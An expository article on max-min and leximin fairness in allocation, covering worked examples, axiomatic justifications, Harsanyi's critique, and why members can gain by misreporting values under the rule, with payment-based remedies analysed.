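# Max-min fairness in allocation: maximising the smallest surplus in a group, and the incentives to misreport

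## What it means to maximise the smallest surplus

Max-min fairness is a standard for dividing goods, costs or opportunities among people. A planner who follows it compares the worst-off person's outcome under each possible division and picks the division where that outcome is best. Economists also call it the egalitarian rule, or the Rawlsian rule after the philosopher John Rawls. Social choice theorists study it as a way of turning many people's preferences into a single decision. Mechanism designers, who work on rules for people with private information and their own interests, study whether anyone can gain under it by lying about their information.

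People can lie because the planner seldom knows what a division is worth to them. Flatmates know how much they would enjoy the big room, and a school's staff know which buildings its pupils could reach. The planner has to ask them, and they know their answers will affect what they receive.

### Group, report, baseline, surplus

The *group* is the set of people whose welfare the planner counts, which may be everyone affected or only some of them. A person in the group is a *member* (most papers write "agent" or "player"). When flatmates split a fixed rent, they form the group, and the landlord, who collects the same sum however they split it, is outside it. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018), in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, designed a rule for allocating a Californian school district's spare classrooms to charter schools. The charter schools are the group, and the rule takes account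 of the public schools that would host them only through the number of free rooms each one has.

*Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness* (Mu'alem and Schapira, 2015) uses the standard notation, in which the planner chooses one outcome $a$ from a set $A$, and each member $i$ has a private valuation $v_i$ that assigns a number $v_i(a)$ to every outcome. A *report* is what a member tells the planner about this private information. Reports can also concern things other than values. *Mechanism design for resource allocation* (Liu, Liu and Tang, 2015) considers members who each bring a private stock of resources, such as network capacity, and report how much they have.

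A member's *surplus* is the value that member places on the outcome, minus a *baseline* $r_i$, which is either what the member would have without the allocation or the price the member pays. Liu and colleagues use the value of staying out of their file-sharing scheme as the baseline. A computer that does not join can still download over its own direct route, so they maximise the smallest gain from joining. Shah and Verma (2026), in *Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations*, measure a bundle of goods against the value of an empty bundle. Most models set that value at zero for everybody, but Shah and Verma let it vary, since a student might prefer no courses at all to a dull one.

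With these pieces the max-min rule is one line:

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \min_{i}\ \bigl(v_i(a) - r_i\bigr)$$

where $i$ runs over the members of the group. For every outcome the planner finds the smallest surplus, then chooses the outcome where that figure is largest. Costs fit the same formula with the sign reversed, because maximising the smallest of several negative numbers means minimising the largest cost. *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling* is one of the works that set the two problems side by side: *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms* (2014) treats the fair division of goods as a scheduling problem in which one raises the lightest machine's load instead of lowering the heaviest.

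### One good, two members

Suppose two members share an hour on a machine. The first values the whole hour at 2 and the second at 1, each member's value is proportional to their share, and both baselines are zero. If the first member gets a share $x$, the two values are $2x$ and $1-x$. Raising $x$ increases the first value and decreases the second, so the smaller value is largest when the two are equal. Setting $2x = 1-x$ gives $x = 1/3$, so the first member gets a third of the hour, the second gets two thirds, and each gets a value of 2/3.

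A planner who maximised the sum of the values, $2x + (1-x) = 1 + x$, would give everything to the first member. Maximising the product of the values would lead to equal shares.

| The planner maximises | Shares | Values | Smallest value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sum | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| the product | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| the smallest value | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

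Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* (2002) illustrates the same pattern with a radio in a shared room, where each person likes one station, some more intensely than others. The max-min planner gives each station airtime in inverse proportion to its value to the fan who values it least. If $n$ members share one good and member $i$ values the whole of it at $v_i$, the same reasoning gives member $i$ the share $(1/v_i)\,/\,\sum_j (1/v_j)$, and everyone ends with a value of $1/\sum_j (1/v_j)$. Members who value the good less receive more of it, so, as Moulin notes, a member can gain by understating a value.

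The result depends on comparing one person's valuation of 2 with another's valuation of 1. If the planner had first rescaled the valuations so that each person valued the whole good at 1, the rule would have split it in half. Moulin accepts that such comparisons are more convincing in some cases than in others. The distance from a home to a post office can be measured objectively, but there is no common scale for people's taste for cake.

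The max-min allocation also depends on the members' baselines. Suppose the second member gives up something worth 1/3 by taking part. The planner now equalises $2x$ and $(1-x) - 1/3$, so $x$ falls to 2/9 and the second member's share rises from 2/3 to 7/9. A planner maximising the sum would keep the same allocation, because subtracting a constant from one member's value lowers every total by the same amount. Moulin reports that this independence from each person's zero point distinguishes the sum from all other rules that combine welfare into one number. A max-min planner must therefore justify the choice of baseline. For problems in which each member has a most preferred allotment, Moulin starts from a benchmark allocation that respects the symmetries of the problem, and equalises the members' gains from there as far as the constraints allow.

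### When money changes hands

If members can pay or receive money, there are two ways to measure how well off the worst-off member is. *Gross value*, $v_i(a)$, ignores payments. *Net surplus* is $v_i(a) - p_i$, where $p_i$ is what the member pays, so the price serves as the baseline. Mu'alem and Schapira define their max-min function on gross values and use payments only to encourage honest reports. *Understanding Incentives* (2013) also leaves payments out of its max-min objective.

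In the shared-good example, the two readings lead to different divisions. Maximising the smallest gross value gives each member a value of 2/3, whatever anyone pays. To maximise the smallest net surplus, the planner gives the whole good to the first member, who pays 1 to the second, leaving each with a surplus of 1.

Suppose the payments must add up to a fixed amount $R$ but the planner may otherwise set them freely. The smallest net surplus can never exceed the average, which is total value minus $R$, divided by the number of members, and the planner can always reach that average by adjusting payments until all surpluses are equal. The max-min planner therefore chooses the outcome with the largest total value, as the sum-maximising planner does, but also requires payments that equalise the surpluses. On gross values the two planners can disagree completely, as the table shows, so a theorem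 about one version of max-min need not hold for the other.

Rent division is a common example of net surplus. Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani (2025), in *Fair Rent Division*, assign $n$ rooms to $n$ people and split a fixed rent so that the result is *envy-free*, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's room at that room's rent. Every envy-free result maximises total value. Each person's value minus rent is at least as high for their own room as for the room they would get in any other assignment. Adding these inequalities cancels the rents and shows that the chosen assignment has at least as much total value as any other, so only the rents are left to adjust.

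For example, two flatmates, Ann and Ben, share a flat that rents for 1,000. Ann values the large room at 900 and the small one at 500, while Ben values them at 600 and 400.

- On gross values the max-min planner gives Ben the large room, because the smaller value is then 500 instead of 400.
- On net surplus Ann gets the large room, since that assignment is worth 1,300 in total against 1,100. Rents of 750 and 250 would leave each of them a surplus of 150.
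- At those rents, though, Ann would rather have the small room, which would give her a surplus of 250. Envy-freeness caps the rent of the large room at 700, and the best the planner can then do is a surplus of 200 for Ann and 100 for Ben.

So a side condition such as envy-freeness can prevent the planner from equalising surpluses. Envy-freeness usually still allows a range of rents, and *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) credits earlier researchers with identifying the rents in that range that maximise the smallest surplus as especially desirable. According to *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020), the rent tool on the website Spliddit uses this rule, choosing the envy-free solution that maximises the smallest difference between a tenant's value for their room and its price.

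### Leximin, and why the smallest number is not enough

Moulin tells a bleak story about a lifeboat. Five people are in the water and the arbitrator must choose which permitted subset to take aboard. A place in the boat is worth 10, and swimming is worth 1. If the boat takes two people, the values in increasing order are

(1, 1, 1, 10, 10)

and if it takes three, they are

(1, 1, 10, 10, 10).

The smallest number is 1 in both lists, so a planner who looks only at the minimum has no reason to save the third person.

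*Leximin* repairs this by maximising the smallest surplus, then, among the outcomes that tie, the second smallest, and so on. Write the surpluses from outcome $a$ in increasing order as $s_1(a) \le s_2(a) \le \dots \le s_n(a)$. Outcome $a$ beats outcome $b$ if, at the first position $k$ where the two lists differ, $s_k(a) > s_k(b)$. The lifeboat lists first differ at the third position, 1 against 10, so leximin chooses the larger boatload. Leximin refines the max-min rule, because the max-min rule allows every outcome that leximin selects. It also rules out waste, because raising one member's surplus without lowering anyone else's always improves the sorted list. In the shared-good example only one division reaches 2/3 for both members, so the two rules choose the same division.

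Many goods cannot be divided, so a planner may allocate them by lottery. The smallest surplus can then depend on whether it is measured before or after the draw. If two people each value an indivisible item at 1 and a coin toss decides who gets it, each expects 1/2 before the toss, but the smallest value afterwards is 0 because one person gets nothing. *Understanding Incentives* uses the expected values before the draw in its "fractional" version of the objective. Kurokawa and colleagues also use probabilities, measuring a charter school's surplus as its probability of getting all the rooms it needs in a building it accepts.

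The plain max-min rule can leave some schools with lower chances than they could have without hurting anyone else. In one example, building A has one free room and building B has two. School 1 needs one room and accepts only A. School 2 needs one room and accepts either building. School 3 needs one room in B, and school 4 needs two rooms in B. Schools 3 and 4 cannot both fit into B, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/2 or less. A max-min planner could therefore stop as soon as every school had a chance of 1/2. But whenever school 3 wins the draw for B, school 2 can take the other room there, leaving A for school 1. When school 4 wins, schools 1 and 2 can each get A half the time. This raises schools 1 and 2 to 3/4 each without lowering the chances of the other two, and it is the leximin solution.

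### Truthful and group-truthful

A rule is *truthful* (the literature also says "strategyproof") if no member can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. Write $f$ for the rule that turns reports into an outcome, $v_i$ for a member's true valuation, $v_i'$ for any false one and $v_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports. Mu'alem and Schapira's condition is

$$v_i\bigl(f(v_i, v_{-i})\bigr) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i\bigl(f(v_i', v_{-i})\bigr) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i}).$$

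Both sides use the true $v_i$, since lying changes what a member receives but not how much the member values it. Both sides also subtract the payment, because a member cares about net surplus even when the planner judges fairness on gross values. Much of the difficulty with payments comes from that mismatch.

Truthfulness is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. Kurokawa and colleagues mention a lottery that gives every classroom to one school, chosen uniformly at random. No school can gain by lying, because the planner ignores the reports, but most of the rooms may go unused. Filling as many rooms as possible, on the other hand, can reward lying. With four free rooms and two schools that need three and two, the planner would serve the first school and turn away the second. The second school could then claim to need four rooms and get them all.

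A rule is *group-truthful* if no set of members can misreport together so that all of them gain. Kurokawa and colleagues prove this for leximin in the classroom problem. Some authors use a stronger definition, under which no set of members can misreport so that at least one of them gains and none loses. Shah and Verma call these the "weak" and "strong" versions. Leximin fails the strong version in a nine-school example from Kurokawa and colleagues, where one school overstates its need by asking for three rooms instead of two. Its own chance stays at 1/4, while the chance of another school, whose needs do not overlap with its own, rises from 1/2 to 5/8. Leximin is therefore group-truthful in the classroom problem only in the weak sense, which is how the term is used from here on.

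### How people argue about the rule

Fairness and truthfulness are separate properties of a rule, and researchers assess them differently. To assess fairness, they mostly write down axioms, which are conditions that a fair ranking of outcomes should meet, and work out which rules meet them. Truthfulness is a claim about every possible set of reports, so it can be proved in general or disproved with a single counterexample.

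Whether a rule can be both truthful and fair depends largely on what kinds of values members may have. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) recalls a discouraging result for members who add up the values of separate items and exchange no money. The only rule that is truthful and never misses a chance to make one member better off without making another worse off is a serial dictatorship, in which members choose in a fixed order. But *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that if each member either likes a good or does not, maximising the product of members' values with a suitable tie-break is fair, efficient and group-truthful.

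Researchers run experiments and study systems in use to learn whether ordinary people find the resulting division fair, and whether they would bother to misreport when a rule rewards it. Axioms and proofs can't answer these questions. One system in use, Spliddit, had been used by more than 100,000 people by 2018, according to Kurokawa and colleagues. They also report that the school district approached them after its representative read about fair division in a newspaper.

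## Axioms: what the formal arguments for the rule establish

Most discussions of max-min fairness go back to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, position or talents. Rawls's answer has two principles. According to *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle*, the first protects liberties such as free speech, freedom of conscience and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and if they improve, or ideally maximise, the situation of the least advantaged group. This last condition is the *difference principle*, and Rawls favours its leximin version for breaking ties.

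Rawls's difference principle ranks whole sets of institutions and applies only alongside the liberties and equal opportunity. A max-min rule for a shared flat or an hour on a machine ranks single allocations, a use Rawls did not defend. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the principle "a macro not a micro principle" and said it does not cover a doctor's choice of how to treat patients. Edgren (1995), in *On the relevance of John Rawls's theory of justice to welfare economics*, complains that economists have ignored this limit and turned the difference principle into a test of how fair a resource allocation is.

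A planner with rooms or machine time to divide therefore needs a separate argument for the rule, and economists have offered several, in the form of axioms, that do not need the veil of ignorance. Rawls also came to insist, in the 1974 article, that max-min as a standard of fairness is very different from max-min as a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

### How a two-person axiom leads to leximin

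In the model of d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, a planner already knows how well off each member would be under each outcome and wants to rank the outcomes. Four conditions on the ranking are enough to force leximin:

- *Independence.* How two outcomes rank against each other depends only on the members' welfare in those two outcomes.
- *Strong Pareto.* If at least one member is better off in the first outcome and nobody is worse off, the first ranks higher.
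- *Anonymity.* The ranking stays the same if members swap places.
- *Equity.* Suppose only two members have a stake in the choice between two outcomes, they disagree, and one of them is worse off than the other either way. The planner sides with the worse-off member.

Equity requires the planner to rank $a$ above $b$ when $b_i < a_i < a_j < b_j$ and everyone else is equally well off in both. The axiom is usually named after the economist Peter Hammond, whose 1976 article contains the argument. The version here is slightly stronger than Hammond's.

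Comparing the outcomes (1, 10, 10) and (2, 3, 3) shows how the axioms combine. Equity does not apply directly, because all three members' surpluses differ between the two outcomes, but the planner can get from one to the other in steps.

1. Go from (1, 10, 10) to (1.4, 2.9, 10). The first member gains 0.4 and the second loses 7.1. The second is still better off than the first, so by equity this is an improvement.
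2. Go on to (1.8, 2.9, 2.9). Now the third member loses 7.1 and the first gains another 0.4, which is again an improvement by equity.
3. Finish at (2, 3, 3). Everyone gains, so this is an improvement by strong Pareto.

A consistent planner must therefore prefer (2, 3, 3) to (1, 10, 10), even though the total is 8 instead of 21. With a thousand well-off members, the chain would have about a thousand steps, and the worst-off member's gain at each step could be as small as we like. If two outcomes have the same smallest number, the same moves work on the next smallest.

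Only the equity condition rules out the sum rule, which meets the other three. If the planner always sided with the better-off member instead, the same proof would lead to *leximax*, which maximises the largest value first. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) shows that if a planner applies leximin, or either of two other standards of justice, whenever a choice affects only two people, the same standard must apply to every choice. This result requires that independence holds and that members' welfare can follow any pattern. Anyone assessing leximin can therefore concentrate on two-person conflicts, including those in which the worse-off member gains almost nothing and the other loses a great deal.

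### Comparing levels without comparing gains

Many people would prefer the planner to side with the worse-off member when the stakes are similar but not when they are very unequal. A second theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers describes circumstances that rule out this compromise. They drop the equity axiom and assume that the planner can tell which of two members is better off but cannot compare the sizes of their gains. Formally, the ranking must stay the same if we transform everyone's welfare by the same increasing function. They also assume *separability*, which means that the welfare of members who are indifferent between all the outcomes does not affect the ranking.

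The outcomes (2, 3) and (1, 4) have equal totals, and a planner with a mild taste for equality would choose (2, 3). A function that leaves 1, 2 and 3 unchanged and turns 4 into 100 preserves the order of the numbers. If the planner's choice depends only on that order, the planner must also choose (2, 3) over (1, 100). The same kind of function can turn any conflict in which one outcome is better for the worse-off member and the other is better for the better-off member into any other such conflict. The rule must therefore favour the worse-off member in all of them or the better-off member in all of them.

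A planner cannot be indifferent between (2, 3) and (1, 4). Such a planner would also have to be indifferent between (1.5, 3) and (1, 4), and therefore between (2, 3) and (1.5, 3), which violates strong Pareto. A final axiom excludes leximax, leaving only leximin.

A similar list of axioms (independence, strong Pareto and anonymity) leaves only the sum rule if the planner can compare the sizes of people's gains but not their levels. If the planner can compare neither, Kenneth Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorship, in which one person's preferences settle every question. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, drew the same conclusion about rankings of income distributions.

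This second theorem is a weak argument for leximin because its extreme result comes from forbidding the planner to consider the size of gains, which a planner dividing rent can usually see. The two economists more or less concede this. They think that once a planner can compare people at all, it is natural to allow comparisons of both levels and gains. Leximin and the sum rule then both meet all the remaining conditions, so a planner who can see the size of gains and still wants leximin has to defend the equity axiom directly.

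### Equal gains over a baseline

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, arrived at max-min fairness from the theory of bargaining. Members negotiate over a set of possible agreements, and if they fail to agree, each falls back on a disagreement value, which serves as the baseline. The *egalitarian solution* gives all members the same surplus over their baselines and makes that surplus as large as possible. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, proves for two members that no other solution has these four properties:

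- *Weak Pareto.* No other possible agreement would make every member better off.
- *Symmetry.* If the problem looks the same from each side, the members get equal payoffs.
- *Translation invariance.* Adding a constant to all of one member's values, including the baseline, adds that constant to the member's payoff and changes nothing else.
- *Strong monotonicity.* If new agreements become possible and none disappears, no member ends up with less.

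Translation invariance lets us set both baselines to zero. Suppose the largest surplus that both members can have at once is 6. Consider a smaller problem in which neither member can get more than 6, and (6, 6) is still possible. The smaller problem is symmetric, so symmetry and weak Pareto give (6, 6). The original problem contains every agreement in the smaller one, so by strong monotonicity each member also gets at least 6 in the original.

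That usually settles the matter, because neither member can get more than 6 without pushing the other below 6. The exception is a problem in which, for example, (6, 8) is possible but (7, 7) is not. If a solution chose (6, 8), we could enlarge the problem just enough to make (7, 7) possible, so that neither member could get more than 7 without the other getting less. By the previous argument, the solution would then have to choose (7, 7), and the second member would lose 1 even though the opportunities had grown. That would violate strong monotonicity, so the solution must choose (6, 6).

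Strong monotonicity separates this solution from its main alternatives. John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the surpluses, has the other three properties but not this one. Symmetry also matters, because a rule that gives one member everything, or always divides the gains two to one, is also monotonic. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the idea to settings where smaller groups of members can also cooperate on their own, and again found that, given some other weak axioms, only egalitarian solutions are monotonic.

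### When there is more to share

*Resource monotonicity* applies the same idea to a stock of goods. If there is more to share, no member should be worse off. Suppose two members share a machine. Each hour is worth 4 to the first member, while $h$ hours are worth $h^2$ to the second, whose work is productive only in long runs. Both baselines are zero, and the time available rises from 3 hours to 8.

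| Hours available | Max-min shares | Max-min values | Sum-rule shares | Sum-rule values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 0 | 12 and 0 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 0 and 8 | 0 and 64 |

Under the sum rule, the first member loses all their time when the machine becomes available for more hours, so they have a reason to oppose the extra hours. Under the max-min rule, both members gain. The planner could keep the old allocation and share out the extra hours, so the common value must rise, and each member needs more hours to reach a higher value.

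If each extra hour were worth less to a member than the one before, the sum rule would be safe here too, because the planner would spread the extra hours around. This is no longer true with two resources. Suppose the first member needs one unit of memory and two processors per job, and the second needs two units of memory and one processor. With six units of memory and six processors, both rules let each member run two jobs. With six more processors, the sum rule lets the first member run six jobs and the second none. The max-min rule leaves both at two, because memory has run out.

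Gugl and Leroux identified the condition under which the sum rule, Nash's product rule and related rules always make members gain or lose together. They call it "Almost TU" because it is close to transferable utility, where members can transfer value to one another as if it were money.

### What the planner has to compare

The egalitarian solution is monotonic, but it requires the planner to measure everyone's surplus in a common unit. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. Both get 0 if the talks fail. If the Union's value is $1-t$ and the candidate's is $t$, equal gains mean a tariff of 1/2. Writing the Union's value as $2(1-t)$ leaves its preferences unchanged, but equal gains now require a tariff of 2/3. Nash's solution gives 1/2 in both cases.

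Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two views of the utility numbers in bargaining theory. In Nash's solution, they only represent preferences, while in the egalitarian and sum solutions they are real amounts, such as willingness to pay. When surplus is measured in money, the unit is the same for everyone, although 100 dollars may matter more to a poor tenant than to a rich one.

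In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that comparing other kinds of welfare between people makes sense in principle. If the same psychological laws govern everybody's preferences, I can ask how well off I would be with your circumstances, tastes and life history. The answer may be wrong, but people make such judgements whenever they decide which friend needs their help most.

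Another response is to rescale each person's utility so that their worst alternative is 0 and their best is 1, and then apply leximin. *On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont, 2012) gives axioms for this rule. Rescaling removes the problem of units, but it treats someone with trivial stakes like someone whose life depends on the decision. Rawls had criticised treating everyone's best levels as equal and everyone's worst levels as equal, and Harsanyi agreed that this would need arbitrary moral assumptions.

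The max-min allocation depends on the baseline as much as on the unit. *Constrained welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems* (Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter, 2021) considers four people who hold 1, 3, 8 and 0 and have 8 more to share. If the baseline is what each person already holds, the max-min rule gives everyone 2, and they finish with 3, 5, 10 and 2. If the baseline is zero and nobody may lose anything, the rule gives them 3, 1, 0 and 4, and they finish with 4, 4, 8 and 4.

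The second division can also be defended with four axioms. It is the only division that shares out the whole amount, takes nothing from anyone, gives the same result whether the money arrives at once or in instalments, and gives nothing to a person who is ahead of someone else by at least the whole amount. Equal shares satisfy the first three axioms, so the preference for the poor comes from the fourth.

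### A tiny gain against a great loss

Harsanyi objects above all to the absolute priority of the worst-off. In one example, a society of two people has spare resources that it cannot split. The resources can fund either advanced teaching for a gifted person who longs to study mathematics or training that would help a severely disabled person learn little more than how to tie shoelaces. If the teaching would raise the first person from 10 to 20 and the training would raise the second from 2 to 2.1, the max-min rule selects the training. It would do so even if a thousand gifted students lost their education, as the chain of steps above implies.

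Another of Harsanyi's examples is less convincing. A doctor has one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Harsanyi says the difference principle favours the cancer patient, who would gain a few months. But if we measure outcomes by remaining life, one patient dies now whoever gets the dose, so the smallest values tie and leximin saves the patient who would live longer. The example works only if the planner has some other reason to count the cancer patient as worse off.

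Rawls's reply that the principle is not for small-scale decisions does not help a planner who wants to use max-min for them. Harsanyi also thought it a poor defence of the principle, since a government dividing its medical or education budget among hundreds of thousands of people faces the same choice. Rawls had argued that giving priority to whoever benefits more would treat the loser merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that refusing somebody resources they never owned is not using them, and that if it were, sacrificing one person's vital need to another's trivial one would be worse.

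Harsanyi keeps the veil of ignorance but gives each person an equal chance of being anyone in society. A rational person would then choose the society with the highest average welfare. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Harsanyi's disagreement with Rawls is moral and that decision theory cannot settle it. Rawls's version of the choice expresses autonomy and reciprocity, and Harsanyi's expresses impersonality.

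Payments can sometimes remove the conflict. If members can compensate one another freely and the planner judges net surplus, the mathematician gets the lessons and pays the other person. Without such payments the objection stands, and anyone who accepts the equity axiom has to accept teaching the other person to tie their shoelaces instead. Harsanyi still believed that max-min would recommend much the same policies as maximising average welfare in most situations, and that it could serve as an approximation in the study of income taxes.

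### Members who cannot be helped, and who counts as a member

Leximin repairs the waste that the plain max-min rule allows when one member cannot be helped, but it violates strong monotonicity. Suppose the first member can get at most 1 while the second gets 10. Leximin chooses (1, 10). If (5, 5) and lotteries between the two also become possible, leximin switches to (5, 5) and the second member loses half their surplus. No repair can avoid this in general, because by Kalai's theorem only the egalitarian solution has all four properties, and in the original problem that solution chooses (1, 1).

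Leximin also treats a member who cannot be helped very differently from one who can barely be helped. In the earlier example, two members value an hour on a machine at 2 and 1, and the max-min rule gives them a third and two thirds of it respectively. A third member now joins them.

| Third member's value for the whole hour | Third member's share | Each other member's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.67 |
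| 0.01 | 98.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 0.09 |

The decision to admit someone to the group can therefore matter more than anything else the planner decides. Because leximin is separable, adding people whom the decision does not affect leaves its ranking unchanged, but adding someone with even a small stake can change it.

If the group includes future generations, who will probably be richer thanks to better technology, the difference principle requires the present generation to save nothing for them. Rawls avoided this by assuming that people in the original position care about their descendants, which Harsanyi considered an ad hoc exception.

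### What the proofs take as given

An axiomatic proof shows what a planner commits to by adopting a rule. A planner who adopts leximin must side with the worse-off person in every two-person conflict, and anyone who finds that intolerable has to give up the equity axiom. Experiments are needed to test whether people who have never seen the axioms find the resulting divisions fair.

The proofs also start from numbers that the planner already has. D'Aspremont and Gevers define their welfare functions as each person's welfare as the planner sees it, and say they are studying the judgements of an ethical observer, not the decisions of a committee. In practice the numbers often come from the members themselves. In the tariff talks, a Union that reported half its true value would bring the tariff down from 1/2 to 1/3. The egalitarian solution would still satisfy all of Kalai's axioms, because none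 of them compares what a member gets from a true report with what they get from a false one.

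## Counterexamples: why members gain by misreporting and payments do not help

Understating a value, which gets the Union a lower tariff, also works for the two members who value an hour on a machine at 2 and 1. Honest reports give the first member a third of the hour and leave each with a value of 2/3. If the first member instead reports 1, the two reports are identical and the planner splits the hour in half. The first member's half is really worth 1, a gain of 1/3. The second member's half is worth 1/2, so the smallest true value in the group falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

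Underreporting works because the planner tries to equalise reported surpluses, and a member who reports a low value needs more of the good to reach the same level as the others. If two members report $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first gets the share $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$, which grows as $r_1$ shrinks for any $r_2 > 0$. The first member can therefore gain by underreporting without knowing anything about the second.

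| First member's report | First member's share | First member's true value | Second member's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.09 |

The second member has the same incentive. If the planner accepts no report below 0.1, each member does best by reporting 0.1 whatever the other reports. They then get half an hour each, a division the planner could have made without any reports.

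### Charging for the larger share

One possible remedy is to charge members who receive more. Suppose the second member has reported 1. The first member then gets a third of the hour by reporting 2 and half of it by reporting 1. Let $t$ be the extra charge for receiving half instead of a third.

- To someone who really values the hour at 2, the extra sixth of an hour is worth 1/3. The charge must be at least 1/3, or this person will report 1.
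- To someone who really values the hour at 1, the extra sixth is worth only 1/6. The charge must be at most 1/6, or this person will report 2 to avoid it.

No charge meets both conditions, and the planner can't charge the two people different amounts, because after the same report they look the same.

The argument works for any rule in which a member has one private number. Hold the other reports fixed, and let $x(v)$ be the member's share and $p(v)$ the payment after a report of $v$. If neither a member with value $v$ nor one with value $v'$ wants to imitate the other, then

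$$v\,x(v) - p(v) \ge v\,x(v') - p(v') \quad\text{and}\quad v'\,x(v') - p(v') \ge v'\,x(v) - p(v).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

$$(v - v')\bigl(x(v) - x(v')\bigr) \ge 0.$$

Under a truthful rule, a member who reports a higher value must not get a smaller share. The max-min rule violates this condition because it gives the least time to the members who would pay most for an extra ten minutes.

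When members share a cost, payments can remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose two members must split an hour of cleaning, which costs the first 2 per hour and the second 1. A planner who minimises the largest cost gives the first member a third of the work. Without payments, the first member could gain by claiming a cost of 4 and doing only a fifth. Payments can prevent this because a higher reported cost brings less work, and the people who mind the work most would also give up the most money to avoid it.

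The planner can therefore remove the temptation by paying for the work. If the second member has reported a cost of 1, a report of $r$ gives the first member $1/(1+r)$ of the work. Let the planner pay that member $r/(1+r) - \ln(1+r)$ plus a constant. A member whose true cost is $c$ is then left with

$$\frac{r-c}{1+r} - \ln(1+r) + \text{constant},$$

whose slope in $r$ is $(c-r)/(1+r)^2$. The expression rises until $r = c$ and falls afterwards, so the honest report is best.

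Mu'alem and Schapira prove the same thing for internet routing. Each network has a private cost per packet, and the planner chooses routes that minimise the heaviest workload. Suppose a network raises its reported cost and the planner switches from routes $a$ to routes $b$, on which that network carries more packets. If $b$ is strictly better at the new cost, the heaviest workload on $a$ must belong to another network, since this one carries less on $a$ than on $b$. The new report does not change the other network's workload, so $a$ is no worse than before. Routes $b$ are no better than before, when they did not beat $a$. The planner can therefore switch only if the routes tie, and breaking ties in a fixed order prevents that.

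### When the payments have to equalise surpluses

These examples measure fairness by gross value. If the planner instead maximises the smallest net surplus, the first member gets the whole hour and pays 1 to the second. A higher reported value now brings more of the good, as truthfulness requires, but the first member pays half of the value they report, so they gain by understating it. If they report 1.2, they still get the whole hour but pay only 0.6, which leaves them with 1.4 instead of 1.

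Under a truthful rule, two reports that lead to the same outcome must carry the same payment, or members would send the cheaper one. Equalising surpluses requires a payment that varies with the member's own report, so the same payments cannot both equalise surpluses and keep members honest.

Flatmates can gain by misreporting in the same way. At the envy-free rents that maximise the smallest surplus, Ann pays 700 for the large room, which she values at 900, and Ben pays 300 for the small one. If Ann reports a value of only 800 for the large room, she still gets it, because the total reported value is 1,200 with that assignment and 1,100 if they swap rooms. But her rent falls to 650, because on her reported values she would envy Ben at any higher rent. Ann saves 50, and Ben's surplus, which was already the smaller, falls from 100 to 50.

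### Weak monotonicity

A member who values several outcomes has several private numbers, and it is no longer clear what a "higher" report means. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation*, supply the condition that takes its place. Hold the other members' reports fixed, and suppose the planner chooses $a$ when member $i$ reports $v_i$ and $b$ when the same member reports $v_i'$. The rule satisfies *weak monotonicity* if, in every such case,

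$$v_i'(b) - v_i'(a) \;\ge\; v_i(b) - v_i(a).$$

If a changed report moves the outcome from $a$ to $b$, the member's reported preference for $b$ over $a$ must not have fallen.

Every truthful rule without lotteries satisfies this inequality. With the other members' reports fixed, a member's own report can affect their payment only by changing the outcome. Let $t$ be the extra charge for $b$ compared with $a$. A member with values $v_i$ must not want to switch to $b$, so $t$ is at least $v_i(b) - v_i(a)$. A member with values $v_i'$ must not want to switch to $a$, so $t$ is at most $v_i'(b) - v_i'(a)$. Such a $t$ exists only if $v_i(b) - v_i(a) \le v_i'(b) - v_i'(a)$.

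The max-min rule fails this test with two members and two outcomes.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Preference for B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Member 1, truth | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Member 1, false report | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If member 1 reports honestly, the smaller value is 4 under A and 3 under B, so the planner chooses A. If member 1 falsely reports 1 for A and 2 for B, the smaller value is 1 under A and 2 under B, so the planner chooses B, and member 1 gets something worth 10 instead of 4. To discourage this lie, the planner would have to charge at least 6 more for B than for A. But a member 1 whose true values were 1 and 2 would pay at most 1 more for B, and so would report 4 and 10 to get A. Payments cannot prevent both lies, because the planner chooses A when member 1 prefers B by 6, and B when member 1 prefers B by only 1.

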